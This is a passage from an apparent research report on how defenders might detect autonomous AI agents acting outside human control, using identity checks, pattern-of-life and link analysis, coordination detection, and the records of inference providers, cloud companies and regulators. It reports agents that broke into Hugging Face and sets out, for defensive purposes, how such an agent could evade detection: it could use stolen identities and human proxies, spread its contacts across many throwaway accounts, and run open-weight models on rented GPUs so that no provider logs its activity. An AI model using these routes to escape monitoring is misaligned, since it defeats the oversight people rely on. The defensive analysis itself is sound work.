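An audit also overstates coverage if it assumes that the adversary needs everything on the list. Suppose each of the eight rows independently gives the defender a 20% chance of noticing Ostrel's agent. The chance of noticing it at least once is 1 − 0.8⁸, or about 83%. If the agent needs only two of the eight, the chance falls to 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Even these figures are probably too high, because the chances are unlikely to be independent. An analyst who takes Ostrel for a normal company will probably dismiss several alerts for the same reason.

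The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed very little of what is in the table. *on the loose*, an essay published by Hyperdimensional, points out that the agents' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, and that the agents neither copied those weights nor tried to obtain replacement machines. As a last resort, somebody could have unplugged the computers. Company registries and couriers would have had no record of these agents, so an audit that relied on them would have missed the best-documented case of the year.

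An agent that meets CNAS's standard for minimal sovereignty might not need much more. Hermes is a supervised agent and rates itself far below that standard, but it says that it runs unattended on a server in somebody's house and that a man called Steve pays the electricity bill. A similar agent without a supervisor would have no rent to pay and no reason to form a company. The only outside records of it might be the household's power and internet use.

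The defender can allow for this by auditing each way of meeting a need separately. Ostrel's agent uses two inference providers, but it might be able to run an open-weight model on its own cluster instead, and then neither provider would have a record of it. When a route requires several items, watching one of them well may be enough to cover that route. If the adversary can choose between routes, the defender should plan for the least watched one. This is a cautious assumption, since an agent may take whichever route is easiest.

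The only thing every route requires is a computer for the agent to run on. If the agent rents that computer, or rents a model running on someone else's, the company providing the computer or model is the first place to look for a record.

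## Checking tools that identify people by face, phone or documents

In the Ostrel example, surveillance of people reached only the company's three workers. Better face recognition or record matching would not have led from those workers to the AI, because these tools can only return identities already in a database.

### Enrolment and matching

Identification starts with enrolment, as when a passport office checks an applicant's documents, takes a photograph and stores it with the applicant's name. Software turns the photograph into a string of numbers called a template. When a camera later takes a new picture, called the probe, the software makes a template from it and gives each face in the gallery of stored faces a similarity score. The National Academies explain that it uses scores because no two photographs of a face are identical. The software then returns everyone who scores at or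 above a threshold.

*Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines the two main error rates in face searches. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery that fail to return the right person. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that return anyone. Raising the similarity threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses. Police investigating a crime may use no threshold and have an officer look through the most similar faces, but an airline boarding gate needs a strict one because staff can't check every result.

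Every later match depends on the enrolment. If somebody enrols under a stolen name, accurate software will keep returning the stolen name.

### How accurate face recognition is

NIST tests developers' software on large collections of photographs. In March 2025 an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC had an error rate of 0.07% against 12 million mugshots, the best result in that category, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. That figure was the miss rate when the false alarm rate was 0.3% (NEC, 2025). At those rates, the algorithm would miss about seven in 10,000 searches for enrolled people and produce about 30 false alarms in 10,000 searches for people who were not enrolled.

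NEC (2026) reported an error rate of 0.06% in March 2026. In August, a French competitor, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), announced that it had come first on the 12-million gallery but gave no error rate. Both companies were advertising, though NIST ran the tests.

Street cameras produce much worse pictures than police stations do, so an error rate of 0.07% is unrealistic for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes accuracy on surveillance images as much lower and harder to measure. It reports at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. One man, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face.

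Error rates also differ between demographic groups. In an example from NIST, one algorithm's false alarm rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for European women. Part of the difference arose because the gallery held over three times as many East Asian women as Eastern European women, which created more chances for a false match. A defender looking for an AI's human proxies could act on a false match and question someone uninvolved while the real proxy carries on.

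### Merging records about one person

Agencies often hold several records of the same person. A bank may have a Katherine Jones and a phone company a Kate Jones at the same address. Entity resolution means working out which records concern the same person and merging them. The software puts names, dates and addresses into a standard form, then selects pairs worth comparing, such as records with the same postcode. It scores each pair by weighing the details that agree against those that don't, and merges the pairs that score highly enough.

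A common way to weigh the details comes from a 1969 paper by the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter. For each detail, the software divides the chance that it agrees in two records of the same person by the chance that it agrees in records of two different people. Suppose the month of birth agrees in 95% of pairs of records that belong to the same person, allowing for typing errors, and in one in twelve pairs that don't. Agreement then multiplies the odds that two records belong to the same person by about 11. An uncommon surname might agree in 90% of same-person pairs and 0.1% of the others, which multiplies the odds by 900. If the two details are independent, agreement on both multiplies the odds by about 10,000.

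Phones and vehicles provide more details for the software to compare. Where the law requires SIM registration, a phone number is linked to an identity document, although Britain and the United States don't require this for prepaid SIMs. A handset has its own number, separate from the SIM's, so an operator can notice when somebody puts a new SIM into an old phone. Number-plate readers record a car's movements. Websites can combine details such as screen size and installed fonts into a device fingerprint, which may let them recognise a returning visitor who has logged out.

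These identifiers are useful even though they aren't part of anyone's body, because people tend to keep the same phone, car and computer for years, and replacing all of them at once is expensive and inconvenient.

### An actor with no lasting body

According to NIST, a bodily feature is useful for identification when everyone has it, it differs from person to person, and it stays stable over time. An AI adversary has no such feature, and the accounts and devices it uses may not be distinctive or stable.

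An AI has no face to enrol, so to open an account it will need either somebody else's identity or an invented one. If it uses a real person's passport, even a perfect check will lead to the passport's owner. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, correctly tracing the 14 users' credentials that an agent had found would have led an investigator to 14 people who had nothing to do with the attack.

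If the AI submits a computer-generated face to a bank that opens accounts from a selfie, a search of passport photographs should correctly find no match. The search would also find no match for a genuine customer who had never held a passport, so the bank would learn little from the result. It might learn more by comparing the selfie with those of its other customers, since one face under several names is suspicious whether or not the face is real.

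If cameras record the same face in London and Lagos within an hour, an investigator knows that at least one match is wrong. The same check fails for an AI, because it can run as many copies as it has computers for, and they can be active in both cities at once under different names. Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, point out that an agent may also manage subordinate agents, move between computers and act for several people at once. So besides knowing who logged in, an investigator has to establish which agent acted and on whose authority.

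An AI can also abandon an account easily. On the German wiki, agents posted an average of about five messages under each of their 3,700 names. A detective who treated each name as a suspect would have found few with enough history to be worth studying. A person who switches accounts usually keeps the same face, home and phone, but an AI on a rented virtual machine (a simulated computer that a cloud company can create in minutes) may get new device identifiers along with the new account.

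Phone number checks are easier to get around than they look, even for people. In October 2025 Europol announced that police had shut down a service that rented out numbers for registering online accounts. It had about 40,000 active SIM cards, and its customers had opened more than 49 million accounts. A website that texts a code to a number can confirm only that a person or program can read the message.

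Tang and Saadé think CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, are insufficient for similar reasons. They also doubt that tools for spotting unusual behaviour will always work, because an agent can adapt its tone and actions to resemble a normal customer's.

Entity resolution may still help if the defender compares different details. Two accounts with different names could share a cryptocurrency wallet, a server or a secret key. The volunteers who followed the German wiki agents to other sites did this informally when they searched for the same odd usernames and phrases.

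The method works only when the shared detail is rare among unrelated accounts. Thousands of customers may use the same cloud company's addresses, and millions may get similar wording from the same model, so a match on either barely raises the odds that two accounts are connected. A reused secret key is much stronger evidence, because unrelated customers should never have the same one. Even then, the match shows only that the accounts are connected, not whether a person or an AI controls them. Tang and Saadé note that defenders can often cut off access or isolate a system before they know who is behind it, so knowing that the accounts are connected may be enough for a first response.

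### North Korean IT workers

For years North Korea has earned money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under other people's names. The employers thought they knew who they had hired, so these cases are the closest human precedent for an AI working under someone else's identity.

Christina Chapman of Arizona ran one of the largest remote-worker fraud schemes that the US Justice Department has prosecuted. Employers posted laptops to her home, believing that their new employees lived there. She kept the laptops switched on and connected to the internet so that workers abroad could control them, and the work appeared to come from an American house. This arrangement is known as a laptop farm.

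A court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. The department said at the time that the scheme had used 68 stolen American identities, deceived 309 US businesses and two foreign ones, and brought in more than $17 million. Agents had searched the house in October 2023, about three years after the scheme began, and seized more than 90 laptops.

In June 2025 the department announced searches of 29 other known or suspected laptop farms across 16 states. In one case announced that day, prosecutors alleged that conspirators had used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies. The conspirators allegedly also set up shell companies, with websites and bank accounts, to make the workers look like employees of real American businesses.

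More careful document checks would probably have caught some of these workers, but many used real people's identities. KnowBe4, a Florida security training company, said in July 2024 that it had hired a North Korean worker after four video interviews and a background check. The check came back clean because the worker had stolen a real American's identity. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when its security software detected malicious files being loaded onto the worker's laptop.

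Amazon caught another worker by timing keystrokes, Bloomberg reported in December 2025. Keystrokes from a laptop in the United States should have reached the company's systems within tens of milliseconds, but this worker's took more than 110. The delay suggested that someone was controlling the laptop from far away.

In both cases the useful evidence came from computer activity after the identity checks. Other records might have exposed the workers sooner. Chapman's scheme used each stolen identity at four or five companies on average, and prosecutors said it had created false tax liabilities for more than 35 Americans. A tax office looking for people with several full-time jobs, or for many remote employees at one address, would have had reason to investigate, though it would also have found some honest people with two jobs.

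An AI might not leave the same evidence. If it did freelance work from computers it rented, there would be no company laptop in someone's house and no keystrokes from abroad whose timing investigators could measure. If it wanted an employee's access to a company's internal systems, it might well need someone like Chapman to receive the laptop. Face recognition and address records could then help investigators find that person, and perhaps other laptops in the same house.

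### Proof of personhood

If existing identity checks can't tell whether a person is using an account, a service could ask directly for evidence that one is. In 2024, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed one way to provide it, which they called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government, would give each person at most one credential. The holder could use it to show a website that they are a real person without revealing which one, and websites could not combine their records to track the holder.

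World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, runs the best-known working scheme. A device called an Orb photographs a person's irises and checks that the person has not enrolled before. The person then receives a digital credential to use online. This is ordinary biometric enrolment, except that it checks for uniqueness and doesn't require a name.

An AI adversary need not enrol, but a service can refuse anyone without a credential. This could protect services that the adversary needs, but only if nearly all of their competitors refuse too. If one cloud company demands a credential and another accepts anyone who pays, the adversary can use the second. Many smaller sites, such as the almost unused German wiki, would have little reason to adopt the scheme.

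People can also lend or sell their credentials. A proxy might enrol in person, pass every test honestly and then let an AI use the credential. The one-per-person limit still matters, because it forces an adversary that wants many accounts to recruit many people. If each proxy had an independent 1% chance of reporting the arrangement, the chance of at least one report would be about 3% with three proxies and more than 99.9% with 1,000. The real chances would not be independent, since proxies who hear the same convincing story may all believe it, but a large operation would still be much more exposed than a small one.

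Proof of personhood is therefore better at limiting swarms of accounts than at finding a single patient agent. Its privacy protections also limit its use in investigations. If websites can't link a holder's accounts, the police may not be able to either, unless the issuer keeps a way to undo the protection. Adler and colleagues wanted accounts to be unlinkable so that the scheme would not become another tool for tracking people.

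### Identifiers for AI agents

A service that admitted only people would also turn away the many customers who use AI agents legitimately. Those agents could carry their own identifiers, which might state who developed them, who authorised them and what they may do. Tang and Saadé recommend records that can be traced across time and systems, and compare them to the lists of components that software suppliers already publish. They also want an agent's permission to act to be revocable if its behaviour changes.

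Few tools for verifying the identity of AI agents existed in early 2026. In *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents*, Hayum, Egan and Withers (2026) examined Agent2Agent, a Google protocol that lets agents communicate. It protects the communication channel and authenticates messages, but it doesn't verify anything about the agents themselves, such as which company built them or which model they run on. Hayum, Egan and Withers called basic identity verification necessary "and yet unbuilt", and asked the US government to help develop open standards for it.

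A trustworthy identifier would have helped on the German wiki, where usernames alone could not show who ran the agents. If OpenAI had attached a digital signature to its agents' traffic, the moderator who took the posts for spam could have checked it and contacted the company months before outside researchers recognised the agents. The signature would have to be added in a part of the network the agents could not control, because an agent that already ignores its restrictions might leave it off.

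An AI adversary could also use a stolen identifier or have none. When an open-weight model runs on private hardware, no developer can sign its traffic. Hayum and colleagues expect that agents may soon be able to persist without a human principal, a person they act for, and note that people are deliberately building platforms for this. An identifier that names the person responsible for such an agent would be out of date or false.

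Identifiers could still make the search easier by accounting for most of the harmless agents. Suppose a service has a million automated accounts, ten of which belong to AI adversaries. If 95% of the harmless accounts carry valid identifiers and none of the ten do, the service can concentrate on the roughly 50,000 accounts without one. About one in 5,000 of those belongs to an adversary, compared with one in 100,000 of all accounts. That is far too low to justify treating every unidentified agent as an adversary, but the service could reasonably limit what such agents may do until somebody vouches for them.

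## Checking tools that look for routines and relationships

An agency with no name or face to search for can look at how people behave. It may notice a phone that makes the same unusual journey every week, or a person who connects two groups that otherwise have no contact. These methods can find somebody the agency has never heard of, but they depend on limits that every human has and an AI may not.

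### Turning locations into a routine

Pattern-of-life analysis starts from a list of times and positions, such as when a phone made calls and which masts handled them. Software groups nearby positions into places and works out when the phone is usually at each one. The place where it spends most nights is probably its owner's home, and the place where it spends weekday mornings is probably a workplace. After a few weeks, the software has a baseline and flags changes from it for an analyst, such as when a phone that is normally at home by 11pm spends three nights in another city.

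Analysts can also compare a phone with the phones of people they already suspect. The best-documented example is SKYNET, a programme that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistani phone records. *SKYNET* (2012), a set of NSA slides leaked by Edward Snowden, describes the programme. The analysts had the phone and SIM numbers of seven couriers. Among about 55 million numbers that had appeared in Pakistan, they wanted to find others used in similar ways, without following calls from one suspect to the next.

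A second set of slides, in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), lists the kinds of behaviour the programme looked for. These included overnight trips, journeys on particular days of the week and repeated visits to places of interest. Analysts were also interested in phones that only received calls, often changed SIM card or handset, or were frequently off. They looked for shared contacts too, and for pairs of phones that travelled together, which the slides call "sidekicks".

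The NSA measured 80 features for each phone. It trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, on six of the seven known couriers and tested whether it could pick out the seventh from 100,000 random phones, repeating the test with each courier left out in turn. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the software wrongly flagged 0.18% of other phones. Popular Science calculated in *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* that this would be about 99,000 phones across the whole database. These error rates are rough because they are based on only seven couriers.

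The highest-scoring phone that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmed Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slides labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, but a reporter who travels to meet militants could leave phone records very similar to a courier's.

The slides are more than a decade old, and AI now helps choose targets. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), the Chinese government used Anthropic's model Claude to analyse social media posts and pick out people for possible questioning or closer monitoring of their movements and communications.

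Most of SKYNET's features would be blank for an AI that works from rented computers, because it makes no overnight trips and has no handset to switch off. A few would still apply, such as having contacts in common with a known suspect. The NSA also had real couriers to learn from. A defender looking for AI adversaries has the agents that investigators found in 2026, but those agents were taking tests, and software trained on them might find only others doing the same.

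### Ranking people in a network

Link analysis represents people or accounts as points, called nodes, and draws a line between two nodes if there has been contact or a payment between them. Analysts then rank the nodes by measures such as degree and betweenness. A node's degree is the number of other nodes it connects to directly. Its betweenness counts the shortest routes through it between pairs of other nodes. If a pair has several equally short routes, each counts as a fraction.

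Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal all call one another, and so do Eva, Finn and Gus. Dev calls only Cal and Eva.

| Person | Degree | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|
| Dev | 2 | 9 |
| Cal | 3 | 8 |
| Eva | 3 | 8 |
| Ana, Ben, Finn and Gus | 2 each | 0 each |

Dev has only two contacts, but any message between the two groups has to go through Dev. With three people in each group, Dev lies between 3 × 3 = 9 pairs. Cal lies between eight pairs, because Cal connects both Ana and Ben to each of the other four people. Ranking by degree would point an analyst to Cal and Eva, while ranking by betweenness would put Dev first. Betweenness therefore helps find couriers and go-betweens, who may make very few calls.

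The ranking is only as accurate as the graph. If Dev used one phone to contact Cal and another to contact Eva, and the analyst didn't know that both were Dev's, the graph would split into two disconnected parts. Each of Dev's phones would have one contact and a betweenness of zero.

### One controller with 40 accounts

An AI could split its contacts in the same way on a larger scale. Suppose an AI adversary runs 40 accounts on freelance sites and messaging services. Each account deals with three people, and none of the 120 people knows any of the others. The analyst's graph would contain 40 separate stars, each with an account at the centre. Every account would have a degree of three and a betweenness of three, and the graph would have no node for the controller. If the analyst discovered that one controller ran all the accounts, and then merged them into a single node, that node would have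 a degree of 120 and a betweenness of 7,140.

A person could also run 40 accounts, and the graph would look the same at first. Other records would be more likely to expose the person, because tools that look for routines and relationships rely on five assumptions that are usually true of people.

Pattern-of-life analysis assumes that an actor is in one place at a time. If somebody carried 40 phones, the phones would use the same masts and move together, so a search like SKYNET's for phones that travel together would link them. For the AI's accounts, the analyst would have only the network addresses of the computers they connect from. Those computers might all be in one data centre that thousands of ordinary businesses also use, or they might be spread across several countries. Either way, each account would appear to stay in one place.

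People also sleep, so 40 accounts with one human operator would tend to go quiet during the same hours. This would suggest a time zone and give the analyst a reason to suspect the accounts are connected. An AI can reply at any hour, although its software may run it on a schedule. Many agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, were set to check the site every four hours or more. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) measured how regularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. It treated agents that scored below 0.5 (about 15%) as autonomous and those above 1 (about 55%) as probably having human help.

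That test could mistake many machines for people. *Form Without Function* (2026), which counted comments as well as posts, found that 99 of the 100 most active Moltbook agents kept irregular intervals. They were clearly automated, because their typical gaps were under four minutes, and one agent's was 0.012 seconds. *Autoreflection* (2026) explains that an agent may act off schedule because somebody mentions it or because its owner's laptop shuts down. Irregular posting is therefore only weak evidence of a person, although posting exactly on the hour, day and night, for a week is strong evidence of a machine. The experts Bollinger and colleagues interviewed also thought an AI could easily imitate human hours.

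Limited attention matters more for link analysis. A person with 120 contacts will answer late, forget details and perhaps hire deputies. Deputies who pass messages between the leader and everyone else have high betweenness, which helps analysts find them. An AI may be able to write to all 120 people itself, so the analyst would see no deputies. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial influence operation in which Claude decided when social media bots would comment, like or re-share. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discuss a suspected Chinese state group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and Claude tracked each target separately. People directed both campaigns but gave Claude much of the work that normally limits how many targets one operator can manage.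 By September 2026, AI was carrying out or coordinating most of the operations covered in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026).

People often need an introduction or time to build trust before they form a relationship, and their friends tend to know one another, so investigators can work outwards from a suspect to the suspect's associates. In the 40-account example, an investigator who started from any of the 120 people would find one account and two strangers, and no further connections. The account would look much like a small business with three customers. Moltbook's agents also formed few lasting ties. Li found that they returned contact about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks, and that 86% of first contacts happened when an agent responded to a new post in its feed. The site's design may partly explain this.

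A baseline also depends on an actor keeping its habits. An AI could change its hours, tools and writing style as soon as it got new instructions or switched models, and the analyst's baselines for all 40 accounts would then be out of date. Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect attackers' agents to vary so much that few of their actions recur often enough for defenders to recognise them. Flagging departures from normal behaviour has a poor record even without AI. A security engineer told Bollinger and colleagues that, despite years of attempts on servers and browsers, "we never really succeeded at that", and that human-written signatures for known threats had worked better.

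However, copies of the same model may share habits, such as the repeated phrases that revealed the German wiki agents on other sites. A defender may therefore learn more by comparing accounts with one another than by comparing each with its own past activity.

### Linking accounts that behave alike

Researchers who study manipulation on social media already make this comparison. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) explains that genuine users usually differ from one another, so a group of accounts with little individuality may have a common controller. The researchers link accounts that behave alike, whether or not the accounts have ever been in contact, and call the result a latent coordination network.

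The AI's 40 accounts form 780 pairs. If a comparison detected links in only one in five of these pairs, at random, each account would still have about eight links, and the chance that at least one account had none would be under 1%. A method that misses most pairs could therefore group the accounts into one cluster, as long as it rarely links unrelated accounts.

The number of matching posts has to be adjusted for how much each channel publishes, because two news channels that cover the same events will publish many similar posts. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) divides the number of matching pairs of posts, c, by √(n₁n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of original posts on the two channels. Two small channels with 100 posts each and 20 matches would score 20/100, or 0.2. Two news channels with 2,000 posts each and 100 matches would score 100/2,000, or 0.05. Without the adjustment,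 large ordinary channels ranked above the coordinated ones.

Bollinger and colleagues suggest comparing infrastructure by looking for common network addresses, domain registrations, security certificates and hosting arrangements, some of which are public. One of their interviewees thought agents might have recognisable preferences when they set up computers, such as favouring certain domain names or cloud companies, or putting misplaced emojis in system health checks. Another pointed out that agents increasingly write new infrastructure for each job, so two systems built by the same AI might have little in common.

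Software can look for similar messages even when no two are identical by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Paraphrases and translations should get similar lists. *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) describes systems that ignore the words. They turn each account's actions into a string of symbols, for example one letter for a post and another for a reply, and look for repeated sequences.

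If all 40 accounts depend on one model, an update by its provider could also change their style or typical mistakes on the same day. Bollinger and colleagues propose checking changes in behaviour against the dates of model updates, but they didn't test the idea. Other customers' accounts would change too. If a quarter of all automated accounts changed that day, two changing together would multiply the odds of a common controller by at most four. A fault in the controller's own server would be much more informative. If only one account in 10,000 went silent when the server failed, two going silent together could multiply the odds by up to 10,000.

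### Botnets and influence campaigns

Defenders have dealt with similar adversaries before in botnets, which are networks of infected computers that somebody controls remotely. A botnet can be in thousands of places at once and run around the clock, and its operator pays almost nothing to add another machine. Defenders can still catch botnets because every machine follows the same instructions. Mittelsteadt and colleagues explain that one shared signature may be enough to stop the whole network. The infected machines also often get their instructions from a common server, so investigators who find the server can look for other machines that contact it.

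Investigators have also used shared code to link more sophisticated malicious software, including Stuxnet, Duqu and Flame, which were used for sabotage or spying. This method will be less useful against programs that rewrite themselves. In 2025 Google documented PROMPTFLUX, malicious software with instructions for a language model to rewrite its entire code every hour. But each rewrite required a request to Google's Gemini model, which gave Google a chance to notice.

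Coordinated influence campaigns also give one operator many identities, and many of these campaigns are crude. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X, 97% of which X had already suspended. Most of the activity was commercial. The researchers could count only accounts whose coordination they had detected, so X may have caught a much smaller share of subtler accounts.

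Small coincidences can connect groups that seem to have different purposes. OpenAI's *"Tech and Tariffs" Campaign* (2026) describes two groups of fake accounts on X. One posted criticism of American technology policy that ChatGPT had written, and the other falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Accounts in the second group reposted material from the first. Accounts from both groups had also quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours, and every account that quoted it was created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Each of these clues might have an innocent explanation, but together they make a reasonable case that the same operator ran both groups. OpenAI could also check which posts its own model had written, which most investigators can't do.

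A case on Moltbook is closer to the 40-account example. Four accounts posted roughly a third of the comments in part of Li's data. Their wording was more varied than average, so a search for similar text would probably not have connected them. But on 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concluded that one person was running all four with a script, but acknowledged that the varied wording could point to several operators.

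All these campaigns were caught. To find out what detectors miss, Antonakaki and Ioannidis used a language model to write fictional campaigns and added them to real messages from up to 195 public Telegram channels. They invented the 5, 10 or 20 channels in each campaign, so they knew which ones a detector should find. The older methods worked only in the conditions they were designed for. A search for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance against paraphrases. A search for simultaneous posting worked when the channels posted within five minutes of one another but failed when they spread their posts over six hours.

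Comparing the meaning of posts worked much better. When each channel repeated the campaign's message four times a day, it separated campaign channels from ordinary ones almost perfectly, even if half wrote in Russian and half in English. It did poorly on quieter campaigns that made vague claims once a day. An analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels there would have found at most one from the campaign. In the hardest case, a threshold low enough to catch 80% of the campaign's channels also flagged 17% of ordinary ones, especially those that relay the same news sources.

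*Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) notes that coordination doesn't always come from manipulation, and that AI agents can reproduce the patterns of an influence campaign without direct human control. A cluster of similar accounts could therefore be a group of enthusiasts, one AI, or several agents influencing one another. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) recommends testing detectors on genuine users who post as often as bots do, because tests on randomly chosen users make the detectors look better than they are.

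Similar wording may also become a less useful sign of a campaign as more people write with AI. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built a simulation of Telegram in which a language model wrote every channel's posts. The ordinary channels resembled one another about 40 times as strongly as real channels do, and no detector could reliably pick out the campaign. Some ordinary channels also began repeating the campaign's claims, and detectors mistook several of them for part of the campaign. Real platforms are much more varied than this simulation, but defenders who rely on wording should still expect detection to get harder.

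## Using the records of model providers, cloud companies, payment firms and company registries

An AI adversary can vary its wording and hours, but it still needs computers to run on and usually a way to pay for them. Companies that sell model access, computing or financial services keep customer records regardless of how the AI writes. Most also check something about a customer before providing service, but the designers of these checks assumed a human would be in charge.

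### Inference providers

An inference provider's account record usually holds an email address, a payment method and the network addresses the customer connects from. For each request, the provider logs the time, the model and the number of tokens, and it may store the prompt and reply for a while. The prompts can be very informative. Models generally keep no memory between requests, so an agent's software has to send the background each time, including the agent's instructions, its notes and the results of its last action.

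The hypothetical agent rents computers through Ostrel Ltd, keeps its money in stablecoins and employs three people who don't know that an AI hired them. A model provider that read a few of the agent's consecutive prompts might see most of the plan, including the messages to the workers. No other company that deals with Ostrel has a record that shows so much of the plan.

Outsiders normally can't see model providers' logs, and sometimes the logs don't exist. Bollinger and colleagues note that some providers let business customers turn off all storage of prompts and replies.

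Model providers' identity checks have been light, though they may be getting stricter. According to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026), Anthropic was preparing in June to ask some users of its Claude models for government identity documents and, in some cases, a selfie. Such checks don't prevent an agent from using stolen access. Developers sometimes leave API keys in public code by mistake, and if an agent uses one, the provider's log will link the agent's activity to the developer.

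### Watching traffic to a few providers

Bollinger and colleagues argue that inference providers are the best place to detect an AI outside human control. A cybersecurity director they interviewed said that a frontier-capable system needs at least 8 to 16 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Systems that use a "mixture of experts", where only part of the model handles each token, may need 72 or more. Few organisations run the best models on such machines, so an agent that relies on one of these models has to send its reasoning to one of those organisations. Each step produces an encrypted request to a known network address. Somebody watching the network can't read the request but can see which machine sent it.

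The director called this "the single most reliable detection strategy available today", and Bollinger and colleagues made it one of their main findings. The claim is still one person's judgement, from a set of four interviews about infrastructure. A software engineer in the same set thought trying to tell agents from people by technical traces would be "futile", because both use the same devices and channels.

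The method also needs an observer who can see the traffic. Bollinger and colleagues suggest that investigators could monitor it without privileged access, which seems too optimistic. Public records of internet addresses show which address belongs to a provider, but they rarely show whose machine contacted it. Elsewhere, the same study more accurately describes the method as close to signals intelligence, the interception of communications. The likely observers are network operators, cloud companies and intelligence agencies.

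Even these records would mostly show ordinary software businesses. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that volume alone is not a reliable sign, because so many developers now use these services, and that only unusual scale or timing stands out. An agent that spends $75 a day would not stand out by scale.

A model provider is better placed than anyone watching the network, because it can examine what the requests are for. One interviewee suggested looking for a continuous rise in how much code is run while the amount saved falls, because a programmer who uses a coding agent normally wants to keep the result. This sign would appear only in the provider's internal logs, so the small number of providers matters mainly because it means that few companies hold the most useful logs.

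### Models that anyone can run

The argument does not work for an agent that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that such an agent leaves almost no outside traces, since no provider bills it or logs its reasoning and its web traffic can resemble ordinary browsing. Suitable models are easy to get. The study cites a count of 8,608 collections of model files on Hugging Face that people had modified to weaken the models' safety training, downloaded 43.1 million times in total. The modified models complied with 80% of unsafe requests, compared with 19.2% for the originals.

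Several interviewees were not very worried about this in the near term. The software engineer said models that run on a computer costing less than $5,000 were "really not that smart", and expected rising hardware prices to push advanced users towards the cloud. Memory prices had reportedly tripled between 2024 and early 2026. But this judgement covered only consumer machines in the first half of 2026, and small models have been improving quickly.

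It also leaves out the range of computing power between a home computer and a frontier laboratory. Sixteen GPUs are beyond most household budgets, but many businesses could afford to rent them. An agent that ran an open-weight model on rented GPUs would send nothing to an inference provider. Such a model can do demanding work. Hugging Face used one in July to analyse the break-in.

Watching inference providers covers agents that depend on closed models, whose weights only the developer and its partners hold. For an agent that runs its model on a rented cluster, the cloud company is the best source of records, but it sees much less of what the agent is doing than an inference provider would.

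### Cloud companies

A cloud company knows who signed the contract, who pays, when somebody logs in, which machines are running and how much data they exchange with other addresses. It doesn't routinely look inside customers' machines, and its contracts or the customer's encryption may prevent it.

The cybersecurity director named unauthorised hardware and spikes in GPU use as the most visible signs of an agent that hosts itself. Those signs would help a company detect an agent that had taken over its machines, but they would not help much in detecting Ostrel, which pays for its GPUs and is likely to use them heavily.

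American cloud companies have no general duty to verify who their customers are. The Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. The law firm Blank Rome explained that the proposed rule would require providers and their foreign resellers to have a written customer identification programme like a bank's. They would also have to report any foreign person they knew to be training a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

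The proposal has not become law. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI legislation, lists it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. VOVE ID's *KYC for Cloud and AI Providers*, a 2026 blog post from a company that sells identity checks, says the final rule has still not been published and that providers would have a year to comply after publication.

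Even if it took effect, the rule would leave gaps. Its identity checks apply to foreign customers, so for an American customer, a provider would mainly have to confirm that the customer was American. According to Cozen O'Connor's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes a New KYC Rule* (2024), the rule covers services on which customers can run software that is "not predefined". A rented cluster clearly fits that definition, but an API may not, because the customer sends text to a model that somebody else has chosen and installed.

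The hosting industry's trade group, i2Coalition (2024), objected that the definition had no coherent scope and that the proposal ignored market realities about access to customer information. The second objection also matters for detection, because a company that leases servers wholesale may know only the reseller. A duty to identify customers therefore has to reach whoever deals with the final user.

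### The remote-access chip rule

A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. For years the United States restricted shipments of advanced chips to China but let Chinese companies use the same chips over the internet. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley traces this gap to a 2009 opinion that cloud computing was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company could therefore rent time on chips in Malaysia that it could not import.

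The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of this gap. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre that it knows will provide significant computing power to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A data centre that starts serving such companies later also needs a licence, and data centres that already serve them have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

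Data centres have to investigate whether anyone in the listed countries owns or controls a customer, directly or through other companies. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, Associated Press, 2026) reported that overseas data centres serving companies in these countries must identify their end users.

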